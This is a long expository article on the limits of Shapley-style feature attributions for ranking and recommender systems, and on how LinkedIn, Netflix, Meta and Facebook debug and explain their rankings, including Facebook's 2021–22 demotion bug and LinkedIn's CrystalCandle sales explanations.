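An engineer looking for a fault needs the interventional answer. If the second team's log broke, a model that uses only x1 would be unaffected, but an engineer relying on the conditional split would check that log anyway. An auditor may prefer the conditional answer, because it can give credit to a sensitive trait that is not a direct input to the model. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, in which lenders used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. Software does not always make the choice obvious. KernelSHAP's published definition is conditional, but it assumes that features are independent and so in practice computes an interventional average.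 The original TreeSHAP estimates a conditional one. A team that moved from trees to a neural network, as Airbnb did, could therefore change definitions without noticing.

Conditional attributions also depend on which features the analyst chooses to list. If x1 and x2 in the first example vary independently around 0, and the analyst adds x3, an exact copy of x2, the formula of Kumar and colleagues gives 2.33 to x1 and 0.83 each to x2 and x3. Together the two copies get a third of a point less than x2 got alone, and x1 gets a third of a point more, although no flat's score has changed. Two auditors who listed different features could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

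Interventional methods feed the model impossible cases, as Airbnb's permutation test did with its eight-room studio. This is hard to avoid in ranking, where many features are calculated from others, such as price per guest. It also makes deception possible. According to Kumar and colleagues, Slack and others showed in 2020 that a developer can build a model that discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial ones KernelSHAP generates, so the attributions look fair. An auditor who relies on attributions from a company's own system would need some way to rule this out.

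### Reading an attribution as advice

A large positive attribution does not necessarily mean that increasing the feature would raise the score, though people naturally read it that way. Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature. The score is 2 − (x − 1)², and x varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so the average score is 0. An item with x = 1 scores 2, so x gets an attribution of +2. But 2 is the highest possible score, so raising or lowering x would reduce it. In Airbnb's newer search model, the scores of some high-quality listings likewise peaked at a certain price.

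Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of failure is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the score and the average baseline score. It is linear if, in a model that simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the credit it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline to the actual case.

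The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution and wants to choose between two descriptions of the model near one item, for example "raising this feature raises the score" and "raising it lowers the score". Bilodeau and colleagues show that, across all the models that a moderately large neural network could represent, no rule for reading a complete and linear attribution can guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss, which is right half the time whichever description is true.

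With a single feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to the score at the item minus the score at the baseline. If the score is 0 at the baseline and 2 at the item, the attribution is 2 whether the score is rising, flat or falling at the item. With several features, changes in a model's behaviour far from the item can also change the attribution, even if its behaviour near the item stays the same. A zero attribution is unreliable evidence that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to identify entry criteria with no effect on patients' survival, an inference the theorem rules out in general.

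This is a worst-case result, and an engineer usually knows more about a model than its attributions. Airbnb designed one network so that a higher price could never raise a listing's score, so engineers using SHAP on it would already have known the direction of the price effect. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, and plain gradients are reliable for very small changes. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, in theory for randomly drawn polynomial models and in tests on eight standard datasets. They suggest instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times, which is essentially what Airbnb's ICE plots did for price.

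*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can give credit to an irrelevant feature and none to a relevant one, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends part of the result to yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. A feature is relevant in this sense if it belongs to some minimal set of facts that guarantees the output. Suppose a feed hides a post only if it comes from a stranger and has few likes. A stranger's post with many likes appears, and its likes alone guarantee that. If both properties are equally likely to be true or false, the likes get 3/8 and "from a stranger" gets −1/8, although it is irrelevant. The −1/8 is defensible because posts from strangers do appear less often, but mentioning strangers would mislead a user who asked why this post appeared.

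### Explaining an order instead of a score

These examples each explain one score, but someone looking at a ranking usually wants to know why one item is above another. Suppose a feed scores each post by adding its match with the user's interests to its freshness. Post A has a match of 3 and a freshness of 1, and post B has a match of 3 and a freshness of 0. With a baseline of zero, Shapley attribution divides A's score of 4 into 3 for match and 1 for freshness, so a report on A would name match as the main reason for its position. But B has the same match, so A ranks above B only because it is fresher.

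If only two items matter, the simplest remedy is to use B as the baseline, which gives match 0 and freshness 1. This also works for flats A and B from the start of this topic, which scored 0.9 and 0.4 under a pair of small decision trees. Averaging the effect of switching each feature from B's value to A's over every possible order gives +0.55 for rating, +0.20 for bookings and −0.25 for price, which add up to exactly the 0.5 gap. This is a fair summary of why A ranks higher, but it would still mislead B's host, who might try to collect more bookings even though the trees use bookings only for flats that cost $100 or more, so they would add nothing to B's score.

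Other methods explain a whole list. They remove the same features from every item at once, rerank the items, and turn the new order into a single number that Shapley's formula can divide among the features. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) uses Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order as before minus the share in the reverse order. In the feed example, removing match leaves A above B, so tau is 1. Removing freshness leaves A and B tied, which counts as 0. Freshness therefore gets all the credit. Engineers can also replace tau with a measure that covers only the top of the list or the position of one item.

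*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) instead uses NDCG, the measure of ranking quality that Airbnb applied to its logged searches. NDCG depends on how relevant each item is, so the attribution does too. If human judges had graded posts A and B as equally relevant, swapping them would not change NDCG, and freshness would get no credit even though it alone decided the order. If the grades came from the model's own scores of 4 and 3, the wrong order would still have an NDCG of about 0.94, so freshness would get at most 0.06. RankSHAP is therefore better suited to explaining which features make a list good than why one item ranked above another.

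Chowdhury and colleagues list four conditions adapted from Shapley's and conclude that RankingSHAP fails all of them, while Heuss and colleagues say that RankingSHAP inherits Shapley's conditions directly. They disagree largely because Chowdhury and colleagues require the credits to add up to a difference in ranking quality, whereas RankingSHAP divides a difference in order. Chowdhury and colleagues also analyse a formula that compares the ranking model with a simplified copy of it, while Heuss and colleagues apply ordinary SHAP to the tau between the new order and the original one. Any function of a set of features has Shapley values that meet Shapley's conditions for that function, so Heuss and colleagues seem to be right about their own version.

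To test RankingSHAP, Heuss and colleagues built a model that ranks job candidates by the sum of their skills, experience and normalised grade. The model cuts the score of anyone who fails the minimum requirements to a tenth. In one search every candidate met the requirements, so these could not affect the order. Ordinary SHAP still gave them high importance, because failing them would cut a candidate's score, for example from 2.18 to 0.22. RankingSHAP gave them a value close to zero. The model also multiplied the scores of graduates of one university by 0.7. In a search where such a graduate had the best record, the penalty cut the score from 2.27 to 1.59 and put the candidate below two others. Of the three methods tested, only RankingSHAP gave the university more weight in that search than in an ordinary one.

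A larger test used tree models trained on two public search datasets. RankingSHAP placed the three most important features an average of 0.1 places from their true rank on the dataset with 46 features, and 0.7 places on the one with 136. Ordinary SHAP, averaged over the top five results, was off by 2.7 and 24.1 places. The true importance in this test was an estimate, made with 65,536 samples, of the same quantity that RankingSHAP calculates. The results therefore show that RankingSHAP needs relatively few samples to estimate that quantity and that ordinary SHAP estimates a different one, but not that the quantity is the right explanation. Heuss and colleagues ask readers to treat the results with reservations, and leave open whether such attributions help in practice.

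Chowdhury and colleagues tested RankSHAP on models that rank text, with the words as features. They sampled 250 queries from each of two datasets and checked whether adding up the credits of the seven most important words would reproduce the model's order. For a BERT model (an early Transformer) ranking ten passages from Bing search data, RankSHAP reached a tau of 0.59, against 0.45 for RankingSHAP and 0.12 for random credits. A tau of 0.59 means about 80% of the pairs of passages were in the same order as the model's, where guessing would get half. With 100 passages, RankSHAP's tau fell to 0.39, or about 70% of pairs.

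The RankSHAP paper reports a study with 30 people. Each saw ten sets of five passages with bar charts of the attributions, and tried to put the passages in the model's order and guess the search query. People with random attributions got about 6.2 of the 10 pairs in each set right, those with RankingSHAP 7.6 and those with RankSHAP 7.8. The paper's text reports a gain of 19.1% over the strongest rival, but the tau values in its table are 0.56 and 0.52, a difference of about 8%. RankSHAP's lead was clearer on guessing the query, with a similarity score of 0.69 against 0.58. Participants were ordering the same passages that the charts described, so the study does not show whether the charts would help anyone predict the order for a new search.

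### Checking attributions against each other and against the model

Engineers can choose among many attribution methods, and if these disagree, at least some of them must be misleading for the question at hand. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees wanted the methods to agree on the top features, their order and whether each one raised or lowered the output, but did not expect the numbers to match. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy contribute to a loan refusal under one method and count against refusal under another.

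Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including KernelSHAP and LIME, on predictions about reoffending, credit risk, news topics and photographs. On a neural network with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for at least some predictions. Disagreement tended to increase with the number of features and the complexity of the model. On text, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. However, KernelSHAP and LIME agreed closely on images divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. None of these models ranked items, but large ranking models have far more than seven features, so their engineers can expect at least as much disagreement.

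In a second study, about two dozen researchers and engineers looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Engineers would then not have to choose between explanations, but methods can agree and still be wrong about the model. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues would also apply to a network trained this way.

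Deletion tests check an explanation against the model. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2026) ran them on three kinds of recommender system, using public film and music data. The features were the items in a user's history. The test removed more and more of the history, starting with the items an explanation method ranked highest, and recorded how often the original recommendation stayed in the top five. The table gives the average over all the removals, and a lower figure means a more faithful explanation. The baseline, cosine similarity, picks the past items most similar to the recommended one and ignores how the model made the recommendation.

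| Recommender and data | Cosine similarity | SHAP | LIME | DeepSHAP | SPINRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, films | 0.646 | 0.812 | 0.644 | 0.431 | 0.410 |
| Autoencoder, films | 0.412 | 0.602 | 0.502 | 0.340 | 0.189 |
| Neural filtering, films | 0.263 | 0.501 | 0.291 | 0.210 | 0.185 |
| Matrix factorisation, music | 0.331 | 0.530 | 0.360 | 0.258 | 0.246 |
| Autoencoder, music | 0.402 | 0.605 | 0.576 | 0.362 | 0.280 |
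| Neural filtering, music | 0.456 | 0.561 | 0.290 | 0.253 | 0.238 |

SHAP did worse than cosine similarity in all six cases, and LIME clearly beat cosine similarity only once. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by passing signals backwards through a network, did better than cosine similarity every time. SHAP's poor result is probably due largely to the version that Barkan and colleagues tested, which saves time by grouping data into ten clusters. The result is weak evidence against Shapley values in general, but a company that wanted quick attributions for a recommender with thousands of items would face the same pressure to approximate.

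Barkan and colleagues propose SPINRec, and its lead over other methods should be given less weight. SPINRec generates several candidate explanations and keeps the one that scores best on a fidelity measure, which gives it an advantage when methods are compared on such measures. Deleting half of a user's history also produces users unlike any in the training data.

In the same tests, with matrix factorisation on films, removing the three items that SPINRec marked as most important left the recommendation in the top five in 94% of cases. Removing SHAP's top three left it there in 99.9%. A short notice of the kind platforms show to users might therefore correctly name the three most influential films and still not tell users how to get rid of the recommendation. Removing a few items had more effect on the music data, but at least 45% of recommendations remained after four were removed.

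### What people do with attributions

If the people who use the tools don't know what the numbers mean, their misreadings may matter more than the mathematics. In 2020 Kaur and others observed and surveyed data scientists who were using interpretability tools, including SHAP. According to Kumar and colleagues, many participants misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for release. Krishna and colleagues add that the participants could not use the tools effectively to debug models. Salespeople and users are unlikely to do better with raw attributions, since the participants had technical training and a professional interest in getting the answer right.

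Kumar and colleagues also describe fieldwork by Passi and Jackson with a company's data science team. Managers judged a model useful from its list of feature importances alone, because several highly weighted features matched their intuitions about the business. When others did not match, a data scientist told them that models use "a lot of complex math" to find things people may not know. If managers treat expected features as confirmation and unexpected ones as discoveries, the list can't give them a reason to doubt the model. A controlled study by Weerts and others in 2019 found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether individual predictions were correct.

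### Where attributions earn their place

Attributions can still help an engineer find out whether a model uses a feature. Under the dummy condition, a feature that never changes the score gets zero, so a non-zero value from an exact interventional calculation proves that the feature changes the score for at least one combination of feature values. If a user's phone battery level got a non-zero value, for example, the engineers would know that the model was using it. A zero value doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, because positive and negative changes can cancel out.

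Attributions can also reveal data faults. Suppose a logging error sets a feature to 0 for every listing. If the comparison cases come from the same faulty logs, the feature's attribution will be exactly 0 everywhere, which is easy to notice if the feature used to matter. A leaking feature, which contains information from after the event the model is trying to predict, should instead receive large attributions. For example, the number of messages between a guest and a host jumps once the guest has booked. If that feature received most of the attribution across hundreds of logged searches, an engineer would have good reason to check when the system recorded it. These checks don't require precise attributions. Plots of the raw inputs take even less work, and Airbnb found its wrong currencies with them, but they would not show that a leaking feature dominates the model.

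Kumar and colleagues partly accept this use. They say attributions may help people investigate a pipeline error or a spurious pattern, but doubt that they answer such questions directly. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. The case for SHAP is stronger with boosted trees, since TreeSHAP avoids sampling error and an engineer can run it on many items. But firms appear to want something more ambitious. Citing a 2020 study of deployed systems by Bhatt and others, Kumar and colleagues say that people use Shapley explanations mainly to judge whether a model's behaviour is acceptable. That is much harder to judge than whether a feature is broken, and the studies of data scientists are least encouraging on this question.

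Tools for calculating attributions are easy to obtain. Meta publishes Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods for PyTorch models, and Google Cloud offers Shapley-based and gradient-based attributions for its customers' models. This doesn't show that either company uses attributions for its own feeds or search results, which would take a lot of computation. Chowdhury and colleagues allowed 5,000 samples for each list they explained, so a list of 100 results needs 500,000 scorings. An engineer can run that many for a few dozen puzzling searches, but a platform could not do so for every search it serves. LinkedIn had a more manageable problem, a ranked list of customers for its own sales staff, and turned the attributions for that list into written sentences.

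## Finding faults: LinkedIn's debugging tool and Facebook's ranking failure of 2021–22

An attribution divides up a score on the assumption that the right model produced it from the right data. Engineers who run a live feed often can't be sure of either. In *Relevance Debugging and Explaining at LinkedIn*, Qian and Qiu (2019) describe a tool that LinkedIn built so that its engineers could check. They say the complexity of the distributed system around the model makes it hard for LinkedIn's AI engineers to understand how the model reaches its predictions in live use.

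When someone runs a search on LinkedIn, a service called the federator passes the request to other services, which hold data on members, jobs and activities such as posts, and may split that data among many machines. Qian and Qiu list five things that can go wrong: a service is down, its data is out of date, a feature is of poor quality, a feature has one value in training and another in live use, or there is a problem with the A/B test that decides which model a member gets. Their list does not include a model that has learned the wrong thing.

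### What LinkedIn's tool shows

LinkedIn's debugging tool lets an engineer send a request from a web page and see its call graph, a map of the services the request passed through, with the time spent on each phase. The tool shows each item's features, the model that scored it and its score. It also lists the items each service returned, so the engineer can see where one service re-ordered or dropped what another had sent. If the fault seems to lie in a particular data centre, cluster or machine, she can direct the request there.

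She can also experiment on the system, which Qian and Qiu call perturbation. She attaches an instruction to the request, the services pass it along, and the service it targets overrides its normal behaviour. The instruction can change a feature's value, select a different model or alter the A/B test settings. Another function compares two items, two models, or the same item in two searches.

A ranking may have changed by the time someone complains about it, so LinkedIn's services send their features and scores through Kafka while they run. Kafka carries streams of messages between programs. Another program, Samza, reads the stream and stores it in a database, where engineers can look up past rankings. Because these records show what a person saw, LinkedIn keeps them for a limited time, controls and audits access, and restricts replay to its own employees.

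### One misplaced post

Suppose that Ana, who works at LinkedIn, regularly comments on posts by a former colleague, Ben. On Tuesday morning Ben announces a new job, and his post appears 40th in Ana's feed. (The names and figures are invented.)

An engineer starts with the stored record, because a new request would produce a different feed. On Tuesday Ben's post scored 0.12, while the post in third place, by another former colleague, scored 0.31. She compares the two posts and finds similar features, except that the number of Ana's recent comments on the author's posts is recorded as 7 for the other colleague and 0 for Ben, although Ana has commented on Ben's posts nine times.

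The engineer now sends two fresh requests for Ana's feed, one as normal and one with Ben's count set to 9. She needs both because other posts have arrived since Tuesday and may have moved Ben's. His post ranks 44th in the first feed and 5th in the second, so the wrong count is the main reason for its low position. She then sends the normal request to several clusters. One returns a count of 0 and the others return 9, so the first is using old data and someone has to refresh it.

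If the record had shown that the service for posts returned Ben's post in second place and the federator put it 40th, she would have looked for a rule that re-orders the feed. If it had shown that an experimental model scored the post, she would have overridden Ana's A/B test settings to see whether the post rose.

The engineer has found the cause of a fault without learning how the model combines its features. Her evidence is better than a correlation because she changed one value and the ranking changed. An override gives one point on an ICE plot, the kind of curve that showed Airbnb's engineers they were wrong about price, but it also includes the effect of later re-ordering steps, which a plot of one model leaves out. The override can still mislead, because a count of 9 might raise almost any post. It shows only that the count matters, and the engineer knows the value was wrong because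 she checked it against Ana's actual comments.

The tool suited models whose inputs an engineer can read in a column. According to VentureBeat, LinkedIn has since built a feed model that processes more than a thousand of a member's past interactions as a sequence, instead of scoring each post in isolation. An engineer could still check whether the sequence included Ana's comments, but one missing entry among a thousand is much harder to notice than a zero in a column.

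### Netflix checks the data before the model

Saberian and Basilico of Netflix describe a similar routine in *RecSysOps* (2022), their account of running the company's recommender. They divide the work into detecting, predicting, diagnosing and resolving problems. Diagnosis begins with reproducing the problem in isolation, so Netflix logs the candidate items, the features and which model was used. It does this only for a sample of requests because logging everything would cost too much. LinkedIn's replay depends on the same kind of record, and engineers at either company can't reconstruct a ranking without it.

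The next step is to decide whether the fault lies in the model's inputs or in the model itself. Engineers trace feature values back to the underlying facts where they can. When a feature is too complicated for that, or is itself the output of another model, they compare its values with those for similar items. Saberian and Basilico look inside the model only after these checks. They use attribution tools such as SHAP and LIME, or custom tools for inspecting the nodes of a decision tree or the layers of a network. They report that this kind of analysis found a bug in the handling of missing values and, in another case, a faulty segment of the training data. Both were ordinary errors in code or data, which fits the more modest use of attributions as pointers to something worth checking.

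### Facebook's demotions fail

Facebook deletes posts that clearly break its rules and demotes some others, leaving them up but showing them to fewer people. It demotes posts that outside fact-checkers rate false, as The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022) explains. It also demotes posts that its software suspects of breaking the rules, until a person can review them.

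On 31 March 2022 the technology site The Verge reported in *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* that these demotions had been failing. The article draws on an internal report that engineers had shared the week before. The engineers first noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed in October 2021 and could not find its cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022. The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until that October. Facebook classed the incident as a level-one "site event", one grade below its most serious.

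News outlets reported a duration of six months, but the time from the start of October to 11 March is at most five months and ten days. Neither The Verge nor Facebook has said when the engineers identified the cause, so it's clear only that the search lasted at least some weeks and that the fault kept returning for months.

The size of the failure is less clear. According to the internal report, as much as half of all News Feed views had been exposed to potential "integrity risks", and views had risen by as much as 30% worldwide. The first version of *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media* (Heath, 2022) applied the 30% to dubious posts that fact-checkers had reviewed. The same evening, The Verge clarified, with Facebook's confirmation, that the figure referred to accounts that had repeatedly spread misinformation, not to misinformation across the feed.

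Joe Osborne, a spokesman for Facebook's owner, Meta, confirmed the incident. He told The Verge that the company had detected inconsistencies in demotion on "five separate occasions", which coincided with small, temporary rises in its internal metrics. He said the company had traced the cause to a software bug, which had no meaningful long-term effect on those metrics. Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) carried a sharper statement, in which Meta said that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug and that it affected very few views, because the great majority of posts are not eligible for demotion. Meta also said that it fixed the bug "quickly" after finding the root cause, which is consistent with the internal report because the delay was in finding the cause.

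The two accounts of the failure's size may also be compatible. If one view in a hundred is normally of a post that Facebook would demote, a 30% rise in those views would add 0.3 such views per hundred, even if the fault could have affected half of all views. This is only an illustration, since Facebook did not publish the true share. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, complained that Osborne offered no data for his claim. Protocol added that outsiders would struggle to check it, because Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track popular posts, to new users.

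### Whether the model was the obstacle

Facebook had full access to its own ranking system, yet it saw the effect for at least some weeks without finding the cause, and took more than four months to end it. This is thin evidence that Facebook could no longer understand its learned models, because Meta called the cause a software bug, and neither its statements nor The Verge's report identifies the component that contained it.

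The known facts about the failure fit a fault in a shared step, such as the code that applies demotions, better than a preference that a ranking model had learned. Posts from misinformation accounts, probable nudity, violence and Russian state media all escaped demotion during the same period, although Facebook must identify them in different ways. A model that had come to favour one kind of post would not produce that pattern. This inference rests on a journalist's summary of a document that Facebook has not released, so a more complicated cause remains possible.

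The timing would also have misled engineers who took the common shortcut of checking recent changes first. A few months before the surge, Facebook (2021) said in a post on its research into root causes that many production problems come from internal changes to code or settings. Its first step was to rank the suspect changes by how close in time they were to the problem. A change from 2019 was at least 21 months old when the surge began, so it would have ranked low. The fault also came and went, which makes it hard to reproduce. Neither difficulty is related to how readable a neural network is.

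Experience elsewhere suggests that ordinary causes are common. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Most had causes that were not specific to machine learning and had more to do with running a system across many computers. Slides published by USENIX (2021) list badly checked releases, overloaded machines and unexpected interactions between systems as the usual causes. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production* describes most faults in large systems as "basic, not subtle". These sources cover only faults that somebody noticed. A ranking model that does something undesirable may never cause an outage, so they provide little evidence of how often that happens.

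The learned model probably affected how much harm the bug caused. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. A model trained to predict engagement would tend to give such posts high scores, and demotion is meant to counteract this. When demotion fails, the model can place them near the top even though it is predicting engagement as it was trained to. An attribution of the model's score would not reveal the fault, because the score could be the same before and after the bug.

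### Faults that show up by comparison

Meta has since described tools that cover much more of the path from data to ranking than LinkedIn's did in 2019. HawkEye, described in an engineering post (Meta, 2023), starts from a drop in a product's overall results. It looks for models whose predictions worsened at the same time, then checks when each new snapshot, or saved version, of those models went live. To narrow down a model's features, which may number in the thousands, it correlates changes in their values with changes in the predictions. If a feature looks broken, the engineer can trace it back through the systems that produced it.

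HawkEye also uses feature importance, but avoids the retraining noise that undermined Airbnb's ablation tests. It removes features from a model that is already running and compares the effect on predictions with the effect in earlier snapshots. If removing a feature changed the predictions by 1% last week and by 9% today, the feature or the model's reliance on it has probably changed. Engineers need the importance figure only to decide where to look first, so it doesn't have to explain accurately why any one post ranked where it did. Meta says this method gives a stronger signal than correlation but takes longer to compute.

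Some of Meta's models also learn continuously from what users do, so a fault can spread. In *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI*, Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues (2024) warn that one corrupted feature in such an advertising model can cause the other features, the training labels and the patterns the model learns to drift. For example, if a faulty feature makes the model show gardening ads to the wrong people, their lack of interest becomes training data, and the model may keep underrating gardening ads after engineers repair the feature. Stopping a bad snapshot before it goes live takes less work. Meta (2024) says that an automatic check reduced corrupted snapshots of its models by 74% in two years.

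Finding the cause still takes effort. *Diviner* (Ghosh and Liu, 2026) describes AI agents that investigate incidents in Meta's recommendation and ranking infrastructure. The agents identified the exact cause in 45% of the investigations that Meta scored and gave a useful direction in 60%. The time between detection and mitigation was about 52% shorter for incidents in which staff used the agents. The comparison was not randomised, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of incident staff used them for.

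Almost all of these methods need something to compare against. LinkedIn's engineers can compare a feature's value between two posts or clusters, Netflix's can compare similar items, and HawkEye compares a snapshot with earlier ones that worked. These comparisons reveal stale data, broken features, wrong model versions and damaged snapshots. But if a model has had an unwanted preference since its first training run, all its snapshots will share it and every machine will apply it, so comparing snapshots or machines won't reveal it.

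Airbnb's early models, for example, relied too heavily on price. The prices were correct, the model version was the intended one, and the network ranked listings as it had been trained to, so LinkedIn's tool would have shown nothing unusual. An engineer who already suspected the problem could have overridden a listing's price and seen how its rank changed, but she would still have had to decide how much it should change, which depends on what guests want.

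One way to detect such problems is to judge the ranking by an outside standard. *MOSS* (2026) describes a system that samples a shop's product recommendations every four hours, has OpenAI's o3 model judge whether they fit the product, and alerts human reviewers. A high rate of alerts in one placement of product bundles revealed a defect in the blending of backfill items and led engineers to improve the algorithms. The check does not require an earlier version of the ranking to have been good, but it relies on o3's judgement, which the team had to calibrate. It can show that a recommendation is poor without showing why.

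The same poor result can have several causes. In an example from *SR-Agent* (2026), three of the first six products on a page are similar shoes. The system may not know that the shoes are alike, may have put them in an outdated group, or may limit repeats too loosely, and each fault needs a different repair. *AURA* (2026) goes further into the ranking model and links a symptom to the part suspected of causing it. In its example, the part that handles cases with little history gives too much weight to overall popularity. The agents base such hypotheses on the code, the data and excerpts from user sessions. According to the paper, these hypotheses are not formal causal inference, and engineers have to verify them before changing the system.

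## LinkedIn's written reasons for its sales staff

Engineers can test a ranking by changing an input, but salespeople can't, so they have to judge from the list itself how much to trust it. LinkedIn's account directors, who look after existing business customers, had this problem. Each director has a "book" of 5 to more than 60 companies that buy recruiting or training products on renewable contracts, and must choose whom to call first.

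*Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) describes the Account Prioritizer, a tool LinkedIn built to help its sales staff. Boosted trees trained on two years of bookings predict how much more or less each customer will spend at its next renewal. The tool adjusts each prediction for the customer's past spending, which gives a score from −100 to 100, and sorts the director's customers by score. Customers at the top will probably buy more, those near zero will probably renew at the same level, and those at the bottom may cut back or leave. The director still has to decide whether to spend the week selling upgrades or trying to save contracts.

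In 2020, LinkedIn began giving its staff predictions without reasons. According to a 2022 report in the Cyprus Mail, the scores were about 80% accurate, but salespeople "were not fully won over". The team selling recruiting products did not know how to adapt its strategy, especially when a customer was as likely to leave as to stay. Salespeople in a focus group said they needed to know the reasons behind a score before acting on it, and wanted to check those reasons against what they knew about the customer. In July 2021, LinkedIn began adding a short paragraph of reasons to each score.

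### From an attribution to a sentence

The software that writes these paragraphs is called CrystalCandle, originally named Intellige. In *CrystalCandle*, Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad (2021) explain how it works with the example of a model that predicts whether a customer will buy more job slots, which are spaces for job advertisements. The model is a random forest (a large set of decision trees) that uses over 100 features. One customer scores 0.85, higher than 98% of the others.

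The first component, the Model Importer, converts the output of LinkedIn's machine-learning platforms into a common format. The converted data includes each customer's feature values and score, and sometimes the model itself. The Model Interpreter then runs an attribution method such as TreeSHAP or LIME. If it has no access to the model, it can use a method that needs only the recorded inputs and scores. For the customer with the score of 0.85, LIME gives the highest values to paid_job_s4 (0.030), job_view_s4 (0.013), hire_cntr_s3 (0.011) and conn_cmp_s4 (0.009), a list few salespeople would know how to use.

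The third component, the Narrative Generator, turns the list into sentences using a file that the model's developers fill in by hand. The file groups related features under a readable name and assigns each group a sentence template with gaps for the numbers. For example, it groups job_view_s3 and job_view_s4, the figures for two months ago and last month, under "views per job". The template for a change in value then produces "Views per job changed from 200 to 300 (+50%) in the last month".

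More than 100 features could produce dozens of sentences, so the software ranks the sentences, scoring each by the largest attribution among the features in its group. If two sentences give much the same information, the software can keep only the higher-scoring one. The table shows an example from Yang and colleagues.

| Sentence | Attributions of its features | Sentence score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
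| Views per job changed | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.6 | Shown first |
| Purchased 30 job slots | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.4 | Shown second |
| Viewers per job changed | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.3 | Dropped as too similar to views |

Finally, the Narrative Exporter sends the sentences to the software that the sales staff already use. Account directors see their customers' scores on the home page of a program called MyBook, and can hover over an icon beside a score to read the reasons.

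The developers went through the sentences with salespeople over several rounds and rewrote the unclear ones. Salespeople were puzzled, for example, by "Distinct countries of job posts changed value", which could refer to the countries where people had viewed the posts or to those where the customer wanted to hire.

### What the sentence leaves out

The sentences leave out the size of each feature's contribution. According to the paragraph for the customer above, the high likelihood of a purchase "is driven by" the factors listed, but the four largest attributions add up to only 0.063 of the 0.85 score. The rest comes from smaller contributions and from the starting value of LIME's simplified formula. A director would not learn this from the text, or that paid job posts counted more than twice as much as views.

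An attribution compares a customer's figures with other customers' figures, while the sentence compares them with the customer's own figures a month earlier. Suppose a customer had 300 views per job last month, when 100 is typical, but 400 the month before. The high figure may well raise the customer's score, yet the reason in the sentence for expecting a purchase would be a 25% fall.

CrystalCandle can hide such sentences. In one sample configuration, the sentence about views appears only if views have risen by more than 10%. The director of the customer whose views fell would see the next reason on the list instead, even if the number of views had the largest effect on the model's output. Hiding the sentence makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful. Developers can also multiply a feature's attribution by a weight between 0 and 1 to lower the rank of features they consider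 predictive but uninformative. They can add facts that the model never used, such as the name of the website a customer visits most, as long as the same sentence contains a feature from the model.

Taking the largest attribution in a group also loses information. If last month's views added 0.6 to a score and the previous month's views subtracted 0.5, their combined effect would be only 0.1, but the sentence that mentions both would still rank at 0.6.

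Some of these losses are avoidable, as a tool from outside ranking shows. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which was built for a machine that crushes ore between two rolls. An optimiser recommends the rolls' pressure and speed, a version of SHAP divides any change in the recommendation among its causes, and a language model writes the explanation. Three experts gave informal feedback. They skipped the detailed breakdowns and looked for the recommendation, and one with no background in SHAP could not follow the section about SHAP values. They also preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". Darm and colleagues removed the raw values and put a one-sentence summary at the top.

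Their text still showed the arithmetic. In one example the recommended pressure falls by 3 bar. The operator had asked for a slightly coarser product, which lowers the pressure by about 3.5 bar, and the ore going in is coarser, which raises it by about 0.5. An operator can see how much each cause mattered and that the two add up to the change. Showing the arithmetic was easier than at LinkedIn because the tool compares the new settings with earlier ones, as an operator naturally would, and its 22 inputs are physical quantities or production targets. Three experts are too few to show that operators make better decisions with the text, and Darm and colleagues leave a formal study for later.

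### What LinkedIn tested

In LinkedIn's first evaluations, ten salespeople rated the recommendations an average of 3.5 out of 5 for helpfulness. Separately, the company compared clicks on alerts in its sales software. For its training products, staff clicked on 5.9% of the alerts from CrystalCandle (41 of 694) and 2.4% of those from older hand-written rules (25 of 1,031). For recruiting products, the rates were 2.3% and 1.7%. But the new alerts also came from a different source of predictions, and LinkedIn did not assign the two kinds at random. Salespeople also had to click before seeing the list of reasons, so the click rate is at best an indirect measure of how useful the reasons were.

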